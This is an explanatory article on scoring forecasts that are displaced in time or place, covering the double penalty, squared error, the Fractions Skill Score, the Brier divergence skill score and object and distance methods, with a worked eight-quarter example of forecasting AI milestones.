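# Scoring AI forecasts and evaluations that are roughly right but displaced in time or place

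## Why can a near miss score worse than no forecast at all?

Forecast verification is the weather-science term for judging forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Most of the standard scores use point-matching, which gives credit only where forecast and outcome agree in the same map cell, on the same date or in the same category. Point-matching works badly for displacement, a common error in which a forecast has the right event but puts it slightly too early, a little too far east or one category too low. Under many ordinary scores, a displaced forecast does worse than a forecast of no event.

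Meteorologists ran into this problem when their models became detailed enough to show individual storms, and they have since developed several remedies. The same problem arises whenever graders hold a prediction to an exact date or place, and people now grade predictions about AI. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks, including AI. It checks their answers to 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

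Displacement in time is the most familiar kind. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts that Google and OpenAI both announced models that reached the gold-medal mark at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast of that result for 2026 would have been right about the event but a year late. A forecast is displaced in place if it predicts an AI-run cyberattack on one country's power grid and the attack hits a neighboring country instead. It is displaced in category if it predicts that testers will rate a new model's hacking ability "medium" and they rate it "high".

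### The basic terms

Verification of a yes/no forecast starts with four possible results, as defined in a guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which is linked to the World Meteorological Organization. A hit is a predicted event that happened, and a miss is an event that happened without a prediction. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen. A correct negative means that no event was predicted and none happened.

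Counting correct answers can mislead. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives, so 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Most of that gap comes from the rarity of tornadoes, but a table of these four counts also can't show that a forecast was displaced. If Finley predicted a tornado for one region and it struck the neighbouring one, the table would gain a false alarm and a miss, just as if he had forecast a tornado that never formed and missed a separate one.

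Many forecasts give a probability instead of a yes or no. Squared error is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Squared error is attractive to anyone who wants honest forecasts because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states the condition formally. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q but reports P, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty the forecaster should expect. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only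 when P = Q.

For a yes/no event the check takes one line. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Glenn Brier introduced the rule, still known as the Brier score, in 1950 because he wanted a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest.

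### A storm in the wrong place

Martin Goeber and Clive Wilson of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, give a minimal example in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* Rain of strength 1 falls in the first of two neighbouring areas, and none falls in the second. A detailed model forecasts rain of exactly the right strength but puts it in the second area. Its absolute errors add up to 2, with 1 for missing the rain in the first area and 1 for forecasting rain in the second. A crude model that forecasts no rain in either area has a total error of 1.

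A displaced forecast incurs a double penalty because the score counts it as both a false alarm and a miss. *Beyond Correlation and RMSE* (Gilleland, 2024) describes a storm forecast with perfect size, shape and intensity that doesn't overlap the real storm. Most traditional measures record a miss everywhere the real storm was and a false alarm everywhere the predicted one was, though the only error is position. A shift in time has the same effect, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) includes it in its definition of the double penalty.

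Gilleland notes that when weather services moved to finer grids, the new forecasts often scored worse than the coarse ones they replaced. One main reason was the double penalty. The other was that a finer grid gives a forecast many more chances to be wrong.

Lledó, Haiden and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) expect human judges to disagree with the score and rank the displaced forecast above the empty one, especially when the displacement is small (*Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, 2023). The Joint Working Group makes a similar point about a model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecast is poor by most standard measures but may be very valuable to someone writing the public forecast for that region.

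Displacement can still be harmful, and how much it matters depends on the user. Gilleland gives the example of a storm forecast that misses the river basin where the rain falls. It is a very bad forecast for the basin's manager, but it may be a very good one for a pilot deciding whether to change course. A score that forgave every small shift would be wrong for the manager, and point-matching is wrong for the pilot.

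### The eight-quarter example

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose forecasters are asked in which of the next eight quarters an AI milestone will arrive, and it arrives in quarter 5. One forecast (Near) puts 100% on quarter 4, another (Far) puts 100% on quarter 1, a third (None) puts 0% on every quarter, and a fourth (Spread) puts 25% on each of quarters 3 to 6. The grader treats each quarter as a separate yes/no event and adds up the squared errors.

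| Forecast | Error in quarter 5 (the miss) | Error in the other quarters (the false alarm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Far | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

None scores better than Near, even though Near predicted the milestone and dated it only three months early. Near's error is twice that of None, which denied that the milestone would come within two years. Near also scores no better than Far, which was off by a whole year. Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024) describe both faults for rain forecasts in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*. Traditional scores penalise a misplaced feature more than a missing one, and they are insensitive to how far the feature is misplaced. A modeller who halves the typical location error may therefore see no improvement in the score.

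The first result depends partly on which cells the grader counts. None amounts to a forecast that the milestone will come after quarter 8, if it comes at all. If the grader adds "later or never" as a ninth cell, None has an error there too, so its total rises to 2 and it ties with Near. Spread stays at 0.75. A rain map has no equivalent cell for rain that falls nowhere, so the empty forecast keeps its full advantage in the weather case. The second result doesn't change, because Near and Far still both score 2 with nine cells.

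With eight quarterly cells, the score also gives forecasters a strange incentive if they must name one quarter or answer "not in this period". Let T be the probability that the milestone comes within the eight quarters, and q the probability of the forecaster's favourite quarter. The penalty for naming that quarter is 0 if it is right, 2 if the milestone comes in another of the eight, and 1 if it comes in none of them, so the expected penalty is 1 + T − 2q. The expected penalty for answering "not in this period" is T. Naming a quarter therefore has the lower expected penalty only if q is above one half. A forecaster who is 95% sure that the milestone will come within two years, but gives no single quarter more than 40%, minimises the expected penalty by answering "not in this period".

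Forecasters who can report a full set of probabilities avoid that problem, because squared error is proper and they do best on average by reporting the 40% they actually believe. But propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities score best on average. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, so propriety alone doesn't determine whether Near beats Far.

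Near and Far get exactly the same score because the milestone fills only one quarter. When an event is broader, a slightly shifted forecast still partly overlaps it, so the score falls gradually as the shift grows. Skok and Pic (2026), in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*, built test cases that show how far a forecast can shift before it stops earning credit. The observation is a single smooth bump on a line of 101 grid points. The forecast is the same bump with some uncertainty around it, and they shift it one point at a time.

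A forecast with the bump in the right place has a mean squared error of 0.19, against 65.07 for a forecast with no bump. When the bump is shifted by about 15 points, the two score about the same. The shifted forecast's error rises to 109.52 at 25 points and 135.01 at 50 points, where it has more or less levelled off at roughly double the error of the forecast with no bump. The bump has a standard deviation of 10 points, so in this set-up a shifted forecast beats one with no bump only while the shift is no more than about one and a half standard deviations. Skok and Pic found a similar break-even point for two scores designed for probability forecasts, so adding probabilities does not by itself remove the problem.

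### Why squared error favours a blur

The best score in the table belongs to Spread, the vaguest of the three forecasts that expected the milestone at all. Squared error does this quite generally, and Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, shows why by splitting the error into parts. Let m_f and m_x be the means of the forecast and the observations over all cells. Let s_f and s_x be their standard deviations, which measure how strongly the values vary from cell to cell, and let r be the correlation between the two, which is 1 if the highs and lows line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Then

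mean squared error = (m_f − m_x)² + s_f² + s_x² − 2·r·s_f·s_x.

If the means and the correlation r are fixed, the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to the forecast's standard deviation, s_f, is 2s_f − 2r·s_x, where s_x is the observed standard deviation. This is zero at s_f = r·s_x, so the best ratio of forecast to observed standard deviation is the correlation (or zero, if the correlation is negative). A forecast should therefore vary less than the observations unless it is perfectly correlated with them.

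At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with half the real variability scores best. If its mean is right, its error is 0.75 times the observed variance. A forecast with the same correlation and realistic variability has an error of 1.00 times the variance, the same as a flat line at the average. Below a correlation of 0.5, the forecast with realistic variability scores worse than the flat line. Goeber and Wilson find the same threshold in their rain example. A sharp forecast of the rain area scores better than the best flat forecast only if more than three quarters of it is in the right place, and the correlation is 0.5 when the overlap is exactly three quarters.

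Spread is exactly at this optimum. Its mean over the eight quarters is one eighth, the same as the outcome's. Its correlation with the outcome is 1/√7, or about 0.38, and the ratio of their standard deviations is the same. Near has a slightly negative correlation of −1/7, because the event did not happen in the one quarter where Near was confident. Squared error is lowest for such a pattern when it is flattened completely. A forecast of one eighth in every quarter scores 0.875, which beats both Near and None even though it contains no information about the date.

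Whether the blur is a fault depends on whether the numbers are probabilities or amounts. As probabilities, Spread's four values of 25% can be an honest report from someone who expects the milestone around then and cannot be more exact. As amounts of rain, the same pattern would mean drizzle over a wide area, when the forecaster expects a downpour somewhere in it. Goeber and Wilson give an example with nine grid boxes, one of which has heavy rain. A displaced forecast of the downpour has no hits, one miss and one false alarm. A forecast that spreads the same rain over four boxes has one hit and three false alarms for light rain and a better overall score, but it has no heavy rain anywhere. They prefer the displaced forecast for developing a model, because only a model that can produce downpours has a chance of forecasting the next one correctly. They leave the matter open for customers, because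 it depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm.

This becomes dangerous when people tune their models to the score. Lledó and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to lower a model's variability to reduce its squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same optimum to show that AI weather models trained on squared error learned to blur for this reason. ECMWF's *Separating the signal from the noise* makes the general point that "not all reductions in forecast errors represent better predictions".

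One response is to keep squared error and report where it comes from. Lledó, Skok and Haiden announced a new split of the mean squared error into three terms, none of them negative, one of which is linked to the amount of double penalty. They use it to screen forecasts for the problem. Their abstract describes the split in words only, but simple algebra on the formula above gives one of the same general kind, which may differ from theirs:

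(m_f − m_x)² + (s_f − s_x)² + 2·s_f·s_x·(1 − r).

The first term measures the error in the average, the second measures the error in how much the forecast varies, and the third measures how far the forecast and actual patterns fail to line up. In the eight-quarter example, all of Near's error of 2 is in the third term, while all of None's error of 1 is in the first two. A grader who saw the terms separately would know that Near predicted an event of the right size in the wrong quarter and that None predicted no event. But Far has the same three terms as Near, so the split shows that a forecast is displaced but not by how much.

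## How much credit should a neighbourhood give?

Splitting squared error into parts shows that a forecast is displaced, but Near and Far still get the same scores. Neighbourhood methods separate them by giving credit for an event that happens close to where or when the forecast put it. For the area or period around each point, the grader compares the fraction the event fills in the forecast with the fraction it fills in reality.

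Ebert explains in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* that each of the many neighbourhood methods rests on its own idea of a good forecast. The simplest, upscaling, averages the forecast and the observations over larger squares before comparing them, so a forecast is good if it has the right average. That suits someone who wants to know how much rain will fall on a whole river catchment. Under the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), perhaps the most widely used neighbourhood score, a forecast is good if the event is as frequent in each neighbourhood of the forecast map as in the same neighbourhood of the observed map.

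### From a rain map to a score

The FSS comes from a Met Office paper, *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (Roberts and Lean, 2008), which examined at what scale a detailed rain forecast becomes trustworthy. The grader first sets a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain, and marks each cell of the forecast map 1 if the rain exceeds it and 0 if not. The grader marks the radar map the same way, then draws a square window around every cell and calculates the fraction of cells inside it marked 1.

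Roberts and Lean illustrate the effect with a cell that has rain on the radar map and none in the forecast. Point-matching counts this as a miss, but in the five-by-five window around that cell, each map has rain in 6 of the 25 cells. The two fractions are equal, so the forecast counts as correct at that scale.

The last step compares the fractions over the whole map. If f is the forecast fraction in a window and x is the observed one, then

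FSS = 1 − Σ(f − x)² / (Σf² + Σx²),

where each sum runs over all the windows. The top of the ratio is the familiar squared error, applied to fractions. The bottom is the largest squared error that these two sets of fractions could produce, which happens when they don't overlap anywhere. The score is therefore 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Multiplying out the square gives an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand: FSS = 2Σfx / (Σf² + Σx²).

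To see how the score changes with the window, Roberts and Lean took a band of rain one cell wide and displaced it by 1, 3, 11 and 21 cells. The score stays at 0 until the window is wider than the displacement, and then it climbs towards 1. For such a band the rule is simple. With a window w cells wide, each band has a fraction of 1/w in w columns. A displacement of d cells leaves w − d columns in which the two overlap, so

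FSS = 1 − d/w.

A rain forecast displaced by 11 cells scores 0 with an 11-cell window and 0.67 with a 33-cell window. When the window is wide enough to always cover the whole map, the score depends only on how many cells have rain. A forecast with the right number then scores 1, and one with twice the right number scores 0.8.

Roberts and Lean also checked whether the score matched what people could see on real maps. On 27 April 2004, all three versions of their model put the rain in the wrong place, and the two finer ones scored worse than a random forecast in windows up to about 85 km wide. On 3 August 2004, all three had the broad pattern right. The finest was visibly better around London, where much of the heaviest rain fell, and it scored best in windows up to about 60 km wide.

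### The eight quarters again

The same steps work for dates. In the eight-quarter example, the milestone arrives in quarter 5. The forecast is quarter 4 for Near, quarter 1 for Far and no quarter for None, while Spread gives 25% to each of quarters 3 to 6. A window of three quarters covers a quarter and its two neighbours. Quarters before the first or after the last count as zeros, which is how Roberts and Lean treat points beyond the edge of their map.

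With this window, the outcome has a fraction of one third in each of quarters 4, 5 and 6, and Near has one third in each of quarters 3, 4 and 5. They overlap in two quarters, so Near's score is 2 × (2/9) / (3/9 + 3/9), or 0.67.

| Window (quarters) | Near | Far | None | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.95 |
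| 9 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At windows of three to nine quarters, Near beats both None and Far, as most people would want. None loses its advantage even at one quarter, where the window allows no displacement. Its squared error there is still half of Near's, but its denominator is also half as large, so both forecasts score 0. The drawback is that the FSS is undefined for a correct forecast of no event, because the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, note that graders usually avoid this by summing the numerators and denominators over many forecasts before dividing. Even then, a forecaster who correctly said that a milestone would not arrive gets no direct credit for it.

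A window that is too wide gives credit for large errors. In the bottom row of the table, each window is fifteen quarters wide and so covers all eight quarters, which gives Far full marks for a date that was a year out. At that width, the score only tests whether the milestone arrives at some point in the two years.

Near gets a perfect score with a nine-quarter window because of how the edges are treated. The rule for a narrow band would give it 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, but part of the mismatch falls outside the eight quarters and isn't counted. Edge treatment matters more on a short calendar than on a large map. Far's score of 0.25 with a five-quarter window falls to 0.18 if the grader divides by the number of real quarters in each window, and to 0.14 if the grader fills the missing quarters with a mirror image of the ones inside. Weather researchers use all three conventions. *Cumulus parameterization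 controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026), a study of rain over the western Himalaya, divides by the number of valid cells because up to about 30% of a large window near the northern edge has no usable data.

### Windows that cover both space and time

A forecast can be wrong in both place and time. In *Spatial-temporal fractions verification for high-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2013), Duc, Saito and Seko extended the FSS to cover both. Their window is a box with a width in kilometres and a length in hours, and the fraction is the share of cell-hours in the box that have rain. They tried lengths of one, three and five hours on hourly rain forecasts for central Japan. The scores rose with both the width and the length of the box, so a grader who allowed only for errors in place would have underrated the forecasts.

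A box also shows how tolerance in space trades off against tolerance in time. Duc and colleagues found that a 20 km box lasting five hours gave about the same score as a 60 km box lasting one hour. An extra hour had about the same effect on the score as an extra 10 km. They suggest that the models' speeds for rain systems may have been off by about 10 km per hour. But they could not tell whether the rain came too early or too late, because the box extends equally far forward and back in time. Near's score has the same limitation. A forecast of quarter 6 would have scored the same as Near did at three quarters, though a late warning may be much less useful than an early one.

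The other extension in their paper deals with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Spread is equivalent to an ensemble of four forecasters naming quarters 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Scored separately with a three-quarter window, the four get 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 0.67, for an average of 0.67. If the grader averages their fractions first and then applies the formula, the group gets 0.84, the same as Spread. *The fractions skill score for ensemble forecast verification* compares several ways of scoring an ensemble and finds only one well behaved, the probabilistic FSS. This version averages the fractions first, as the formula in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) shows.

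A window fraction is easy to misread as the probability that the event happens somewhere in the window. Spread's average over quarters 4 to 6 is 25%, but it gives the milestone a 75% chance of arriving in one of those three quarters. *Generating probabilistic forecasts from convection-allowing ensembles using neighborhood approaches* distinguishes two common neighbourhood methods that look alike but differ in the same way, since one gives the chance of an event in a single cell and the other gives its chance within a larger area.

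Some scores use the second idea. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, widens the event on both maps by counting a cell as rainy if any cell in its window is rainy. It then applies ordinary point-matching. For Near and a three-quarter window, this gives two hits, one miss and one false alarm. The score is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which is 0.50.

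### When is a window wide enough?

A curve of scores against window widths is hard to use unless somebody decides what score is good enough. Roberts and Lean proposed a target of

0.5 + b/2,

where b is the base rate, the share of cells in which the event occurred. The narrowest window that reaches the target is the smallest scale at which they regard the forecast as useful. If the event is rare, the target is close to 0.5. For the displaced band, setting 1 − d/w equal to 0.5 gives w = 2d, so the useful window is about twice the displacement.

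The test covered 40 forecasts from ten days of showers and thunderstorms in the summers of 2003 and 2004. For the heaviest 5% of rainfall, a model with 1 km cells reached the target with a 65 km neighbourhood, while one with 12 km cells needed 84 km. The finer model was better, but its forecasts were still too imprecise to rely on for a single village.

In the eight-quarter example, the base rate is one eighth, so the target is 0.56. Near and Spread both reach it with a window of three quarters. Far needs a window of nine quarters, which is longer than the forecast period.

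The target is still standard. The Himalayan rainfall study uses it, and *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) gives the common short version, that scores above 0.5 are generally considered useful. Antonio and Aitchison argue that the target has no clear meaning as a test of skill. Roberts and Lean described it as the single-cell score of a forecast that gives the base rate everywhere. That forecast's average squared error is b(1 − b), which is the formula's numerator. But the denominator, 2b, comes from a different forecast, which scatters ones and zeros at random. Using the base-rate forecast in both places gives a score of 2b/(1 + b). For the eight quarters that is 0.22, far below the target of 0.56.

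Their replacement is the score that a random forecast would get. It marks each cell 1 with probability b, independently of all the others. If s is the standard deviation of the observed window fractions, the baseline is

FSS(random) = 2b² / (2b² + b(1 − b)/w² + s²).

At a window of one cell this equals b. It rises as the window widens, because averaging smooths both the random forecast and the observations. On a calendar, a window holds w cells rather than w², so the middle term becomes b(1 − b)/w. Ignoring the edges, the baseline for the eight quarters is then about 0.13 at a window of one quarter, 0.33 at three, 0.50 at five and 0.64 at seven. These values are only a rough guide for such a short timeline, but against them Spread is better than chance even at one quarter, where it misses the usual target, and Far is still worse than chance at seven.

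Antonio and Aitchison applied both standards to ECMWF's rain forecasts for East Africa. The forecast for the evening of 15 March 2019 reached the usual target in windows about 2,000 km wide. At that width the forecast and observed fractions had a strongly negative correlation, so the model tended to predict the most rain in the regions that had the least. It beat the random baseline only at widths below about 200 km. A forecast from 1 March beat the random baseline at every width but did not reach the usual target until about 100 km, so judging it by the target would have wrongly dismissed its fine detail. On 16 March the forecast fell below the baseline at around 1,000 km and rose above it again at about 3,000 km. They conclude that a forecast can have skill over certain ranges of scale, and that looking for one minimum useful scale may be a mistake.

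They recommend keeping the old target as a way to estimate displacement. Tests on simple shapes and on real forecasts support this use. A grader who wants to know how far off a forecast was can find the window width at which the score passes about 0.5 and halve it. To find out whether the forecast was better than guessing, the grader needs to compare it with the random baseline or some other simple forecast.

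### Too many events, too little detail

The FSS measures a forecast against a reference built partly from the forecast itself, and this creates a way to score better by being wrong. Antonio analyses it by rewriting the score in terms of averages, standard deviations and correlations. Let R be the forecast's average frequency divided by the observed one, and C the standard deviation of the observed fractions divided by their average. If the forecast fractions vary as much as the observed ones and have a correlation of r with them, then

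FSS = 2(R + C²r) / (1 + R² + 2C²).

A score that didn't reward biased forecasts would be highest at R = 1, but this one is highest there only if the correlation is perfect or the fractions hardly vary. With C = 1 and no correlation, the score is highest at R = √3, which means predicting 73% too many events. That raises the score from 0.50 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.5, the score is highest when the forecast predicts 30% too many events, and the gain is only about 0.02. Antonio finds that gains above 0.05 appear when the correlation is below 0.5 and are largest for medium-sized windows.

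Spread is a small example of the same fault. At a window of one quarter it scores 0.40. If it put 50% on each of its four quarters instead of 25%, it would score 0.50, even though its probabilities would add up to 200%. A grader can reject such a forecast for a single milestone, but rainstorms can happen more than once, so there are no obvious grounds for rejecting a forecast that expects too many.

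One remedy is to use a fixed reference. Stein and Stoop (2024), in *Evaluation of probabilistic forecasts of binary events with the neighborhood Brier divergence skill score*, keep the squared error of the window fractions but compare it with the error of a forecast that always gives the average observed frequency. Their Brier Divergence Skill Score (BDnSS) is

BDnSS = 1 − Σ(f − x)² / Σ(c − x)²,

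where c is the fraction in the reference forecast. A score of 0 means no better than the reference, and there is no lower limit. In an earlier presentation, Stein and Stoop (2023), in *Use of the neighborhood Brier Divergence for ensemble forecasts verification*, describe the underlying squared error as proper at the scale of the window: forecasters do best on average by reporting the fraction they expect in each window. Doubling Spread's probabilities would therefore not pay. They also point out that a fixed reference always ranks forecasts in the same order as the squared error does, which the FSS does not.

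For the eight quarters the reference is one eighth in every window, and the scores come out as follows.

| BDnSS | Near | Far | None | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 quarters | −0.07 | −1.67 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

With one-quarter credit, the double penalty returns in full and None beats Near. With three-quarters credit, Near scores well above None but just below the flat reference. On the FSS, Near scores higher than the flat reference, 0.67 to 0.55.

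Antonio shows that the difference is general. The BDnSS is based on squared error, so it also rewards blurring, and the best ratio of forecast to observed standard deviation is again equal to the correlation. The FSS usually rewards blurring too, but its optimum is less blurred. At a correlation of 0.5, with the right average frequency and C = 1, the best ratio is 0.65 for the FSS and 0.5 for the BDnSS. With C = 3, which is typical of smaller windows or rarer events, the best ratio rises to 0.91 for the FSS and stays at 0.5 for the BDnSS. At that correlation, blurring a forecast to the optimum raises the BDnSS by about 0.1 and the FSS by about 0.01 or less. As the window grows and C approaches zero, the optimal amount of blur becomes the same for both scores.

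*A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) reports that small-scale noise also inflated the basic FSS at medium window sizes, though the ensemble version did not seem to have this flaw.

### Percentile thresholds and lists of milestones

Antonio recommends keeping the FSS but using percentile thresholds to remove any error in frequency before computing it. The grader marks the wettest 5% of cells on each map, for example, rather than every cell with more than 4 mm of rain. Both maps then have the same number of marked cells, so over-predicting rain no longer raises the score. Roberts and Lean had already used percentiles to isolate errors of position. Their 12 km model did much worse than their 4 km model at thresholds of 4 and 16 mm, but the two had similar skill at percentile thresholds. The 12 km model placed rain about as well as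 the 4 km model, and its main fault was predicting too little heavy rain.

The closest parallel in AI is a quantity that changes over time, such as the best score on a benchmark. A grader could mark the two quarters with the largest predicted gains and the two with the largest actual gains, then compare them using a window three quarters long. This would test whether the forecaster knew when the jumps would come, regardless of their size.

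Scoring a list of milestones takes more work. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 40 milestones in each of eight quarters, and 15 of the milestones arrive. The grader can give each milestone its own row and run the window only along the row, so that a forecast for one milestone never earns credit for another. A percentile threshold then keeps only the 15 entries with the highest probabilities. The score shows whether the forecaster's strongest expectations were roughly right, but it doesn't depend on whether the probabilities implied 15 arrivals or 30. Expecting twice as many milestones as arrive may be the most important mistake in a forecast of AI progress, so the grader should report the expected and actual numbers next to the score.

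The method also needs values it can rank. A bare list of names and dates gives every entry the same weight, and None has no top-rated quarter to mark. For events that either happen or don't, where percentiles may be unusable, Antonio recommends the BDnSS. Over-predicting can't improve this score, although it favours blurred forecasts more strongly.

Percentiles also don't equalise the frequencies if the grader puts zeros beyond the edges. Far names one quarter and the milestone fills one quarter, but with a window three quarters wide, Far's fractions add up to only two thirds because the rest falls before quarter 1. Antonio and Aitchison use mirror-image edges for this reason. With those edges, Far's fractions add up to 1, but its score for this window is still 0.

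## Can the displacement be measured instead of forgiven?

A neighbourhood score can show that Near beats Far, but a grader who sees only Near's score of 0.67 can't tell that Near was one quarter early. Other methods report the size of the error directly. In the eight-quarter example, where the milestone arrives in quarter 5, Near is 1 quarter off and Far is 4. None has no distance until somebody chooses a penalty for a missing event. The methods' designers have chosen it in different ways, sometimes through a default setting that is easy to overlook.

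### Pairing storms with storms

Object methods start by turning each rain map into a list of features. Most use a threshold, according to *Intercomparison of Spatial Verification Methods* by Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues, so a storm is a connected patch of cells with more than a certain amount of rain. The grader then needs rules for grouping patches and for matching forecast patches to real ones.

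The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE) smooths the map before applying the threshold, and merges patches that lie inside the same contour at a lower threshold. It then compares forecast and observed objects by the distance between their centres, the distance between their edges, and their orientation, relative size and overlap. It combines these measures into a single "interest" value, using weights the user chooses, and matches objects whose value is high enough. The output lists the matched objects with their differences in place, size, angle and intensity. For an unmatched object, the grader learns only that it was a miss or a false alarm.

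The contiguous rain area (CRA) method shifts a forecast rain area across the map until it best fits the observed one, for example until the two overlap most. The distance it shifts is the displacement. The method then divides the total error into parts due to displacement, volume and pattern.

SAL, short for structure, amplitude and location, needs no matching. It gives three numbers for a whole region, each zero for a perfect forecast. Amplitude compares the total rain, structure compares the size and shape of the rain areas, and location compares where the rain is centred and how scattered it is. SAL doesn't count an extra storm separately as a false alarm, but the storm raises the total and usually shifts the centre. A forecast with no rain has no centre, so its location error is undefined.

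### Moving the whole map

Field deformation methods work on the full map of rain amounts, without needing to identify storms. In the Displacement and Amplitude Score (DAS), an algorithm finds a set of arrows that morph one map into the other. LMU Munich's *Forecast Verification* explains that the score has two parts, the average length of the arrows and the root mean square error that remains after the morphing. If the algorithm finds no match for a forecast storm within its maximum search distance, the arrows point inwards and shrink the storm, and the error counts as amplitude instead of displacement.

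Image warping similarly compares how much a forecast is deformed with how much its error falls as a result. *Spatial Forecast Verification* (2010) applied it in space and time to rain forecasts from two American centres, NCEP and NCAR. NCEP's model had better scores before warping, but NCAR's needed far less deformation for a much larger reduction in error. This is probably because NCEP's model predicted light rain over much too wide an area, which shifting cannot correct.

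Gilleland (2021), in *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance*, warns that the warping algorithm may compress the entire map into a ball or push it off the edge. He thinks the biggest challenge may be deciding how heavily to weigh deformation relative to the remaining error.

### Distances between sets of cells

Distance measures compare two maps on which every cell is either marked or unmarked, and return one number. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a marked cell on either map to the nearest marked cell on the other, so one stray cell can change it completely. The partial Hausdorff distance reduces this problem by replacing the maximum with a lower value, such as the 75th percentile. The mean error distance uses the average, but it responds weakly to the number of marked cells, so forecasters can game it by marking too many or too few. For every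 cell, marked or not, Baddeley's measure compares the distance to the nearest marked cell on the two maps, and its value can depend on where in the map the marked cells lie.

Most of these measures can't be computed if one map is empty, because there is no nearest marked cell to measure to. Graders sometimes substitute a large distance. But adding a single stray cell to the empty map may then change the score drastically, even though the map has hardly changed.

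Gilleland designed two measures to avoid this. Both start from the product

y = (cells marked on only one map) × (sum of the distances from each marked cell to the nearest marked cell on the other map).

The measure G is the cube root of y. The other measure is

G_β = max(1 − y/β, 0),

where 1 is a perfect match and the user chooses β as the value of y at which a forecast becomes worthless. For empty maps Gilleland still uses D, for which he suggests the number of cells on the map, but multiplying by the number of mismatched cells keeps a few stray ones from dominating the result.

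On the eight-quarter calendar, Near has two mismatched quarters and distances of 1 in each direction, so y = 2 × 2 = 4. Far has y = 2 × 8 = 16. With D set to 8, None has y = 1 × 8 = 8. If β is half the square of the number of cells, a value that Gilleland uses often, G_β is 0.88 for Near, 0.75 for None and 0.50 for Far. A forecast displaced by d quarters has y = 4d, so it scores better than None only if d is less than 2. This limit is a by-product of the calendar's length, and on a sixteen-quarter calendar it would be 4.

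### Moving the rain at least cost

Transport distance treats the forecast as a quantity of water and asks how far it would have to move, on average, to match the rain that fell. There are many ways to move it, and the grader wants the one with the least total movement. Finding the exact answer takes too long on large maps, so the Precipitation Attribution Distance (PAD) uses a shortcut. Skok and Lledó (2024), in *Spatial Verification of Global Precipitation Forecasts*, describe the steps:

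1. Scale both maps so that they contain the same total amount of rain.
2. Pick a rainy cell at random on one map and find the nearest rainy cell on the other.
3. Match as much rain as the two cells have in common, record the amount a and the distance d, and subtract that amount from both.
4. Repeat from the other map, alternating until no rain is left.

PAD is the average distance weighted by the amounts, Σda / Σa. For two identical circular storms 50 grid points apart, it was 50.1. Skok and Lledó also applied PAD to seven years of global rain forecasts from ECMWF and found that location errors grew steadily as forecasts reached further ahead.

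Because the maps are scaled, a forecast that puts all the rain in the right places but doubles the amount gets a perfect score. Scaling also makes an event with no partner hard to see, because all the forecast rain has to be matched to observed rain. Suppose attacks of equal size happen in quarters 5 and 8, but the forecast has only the one in quarter 5. After scaling, half of the forecast attack must move three quarters, so PAD gives an average displacement of 1.5 quarters even though the actual fault was a missed attack. An empty forecast can't be scaled, so it has no score.

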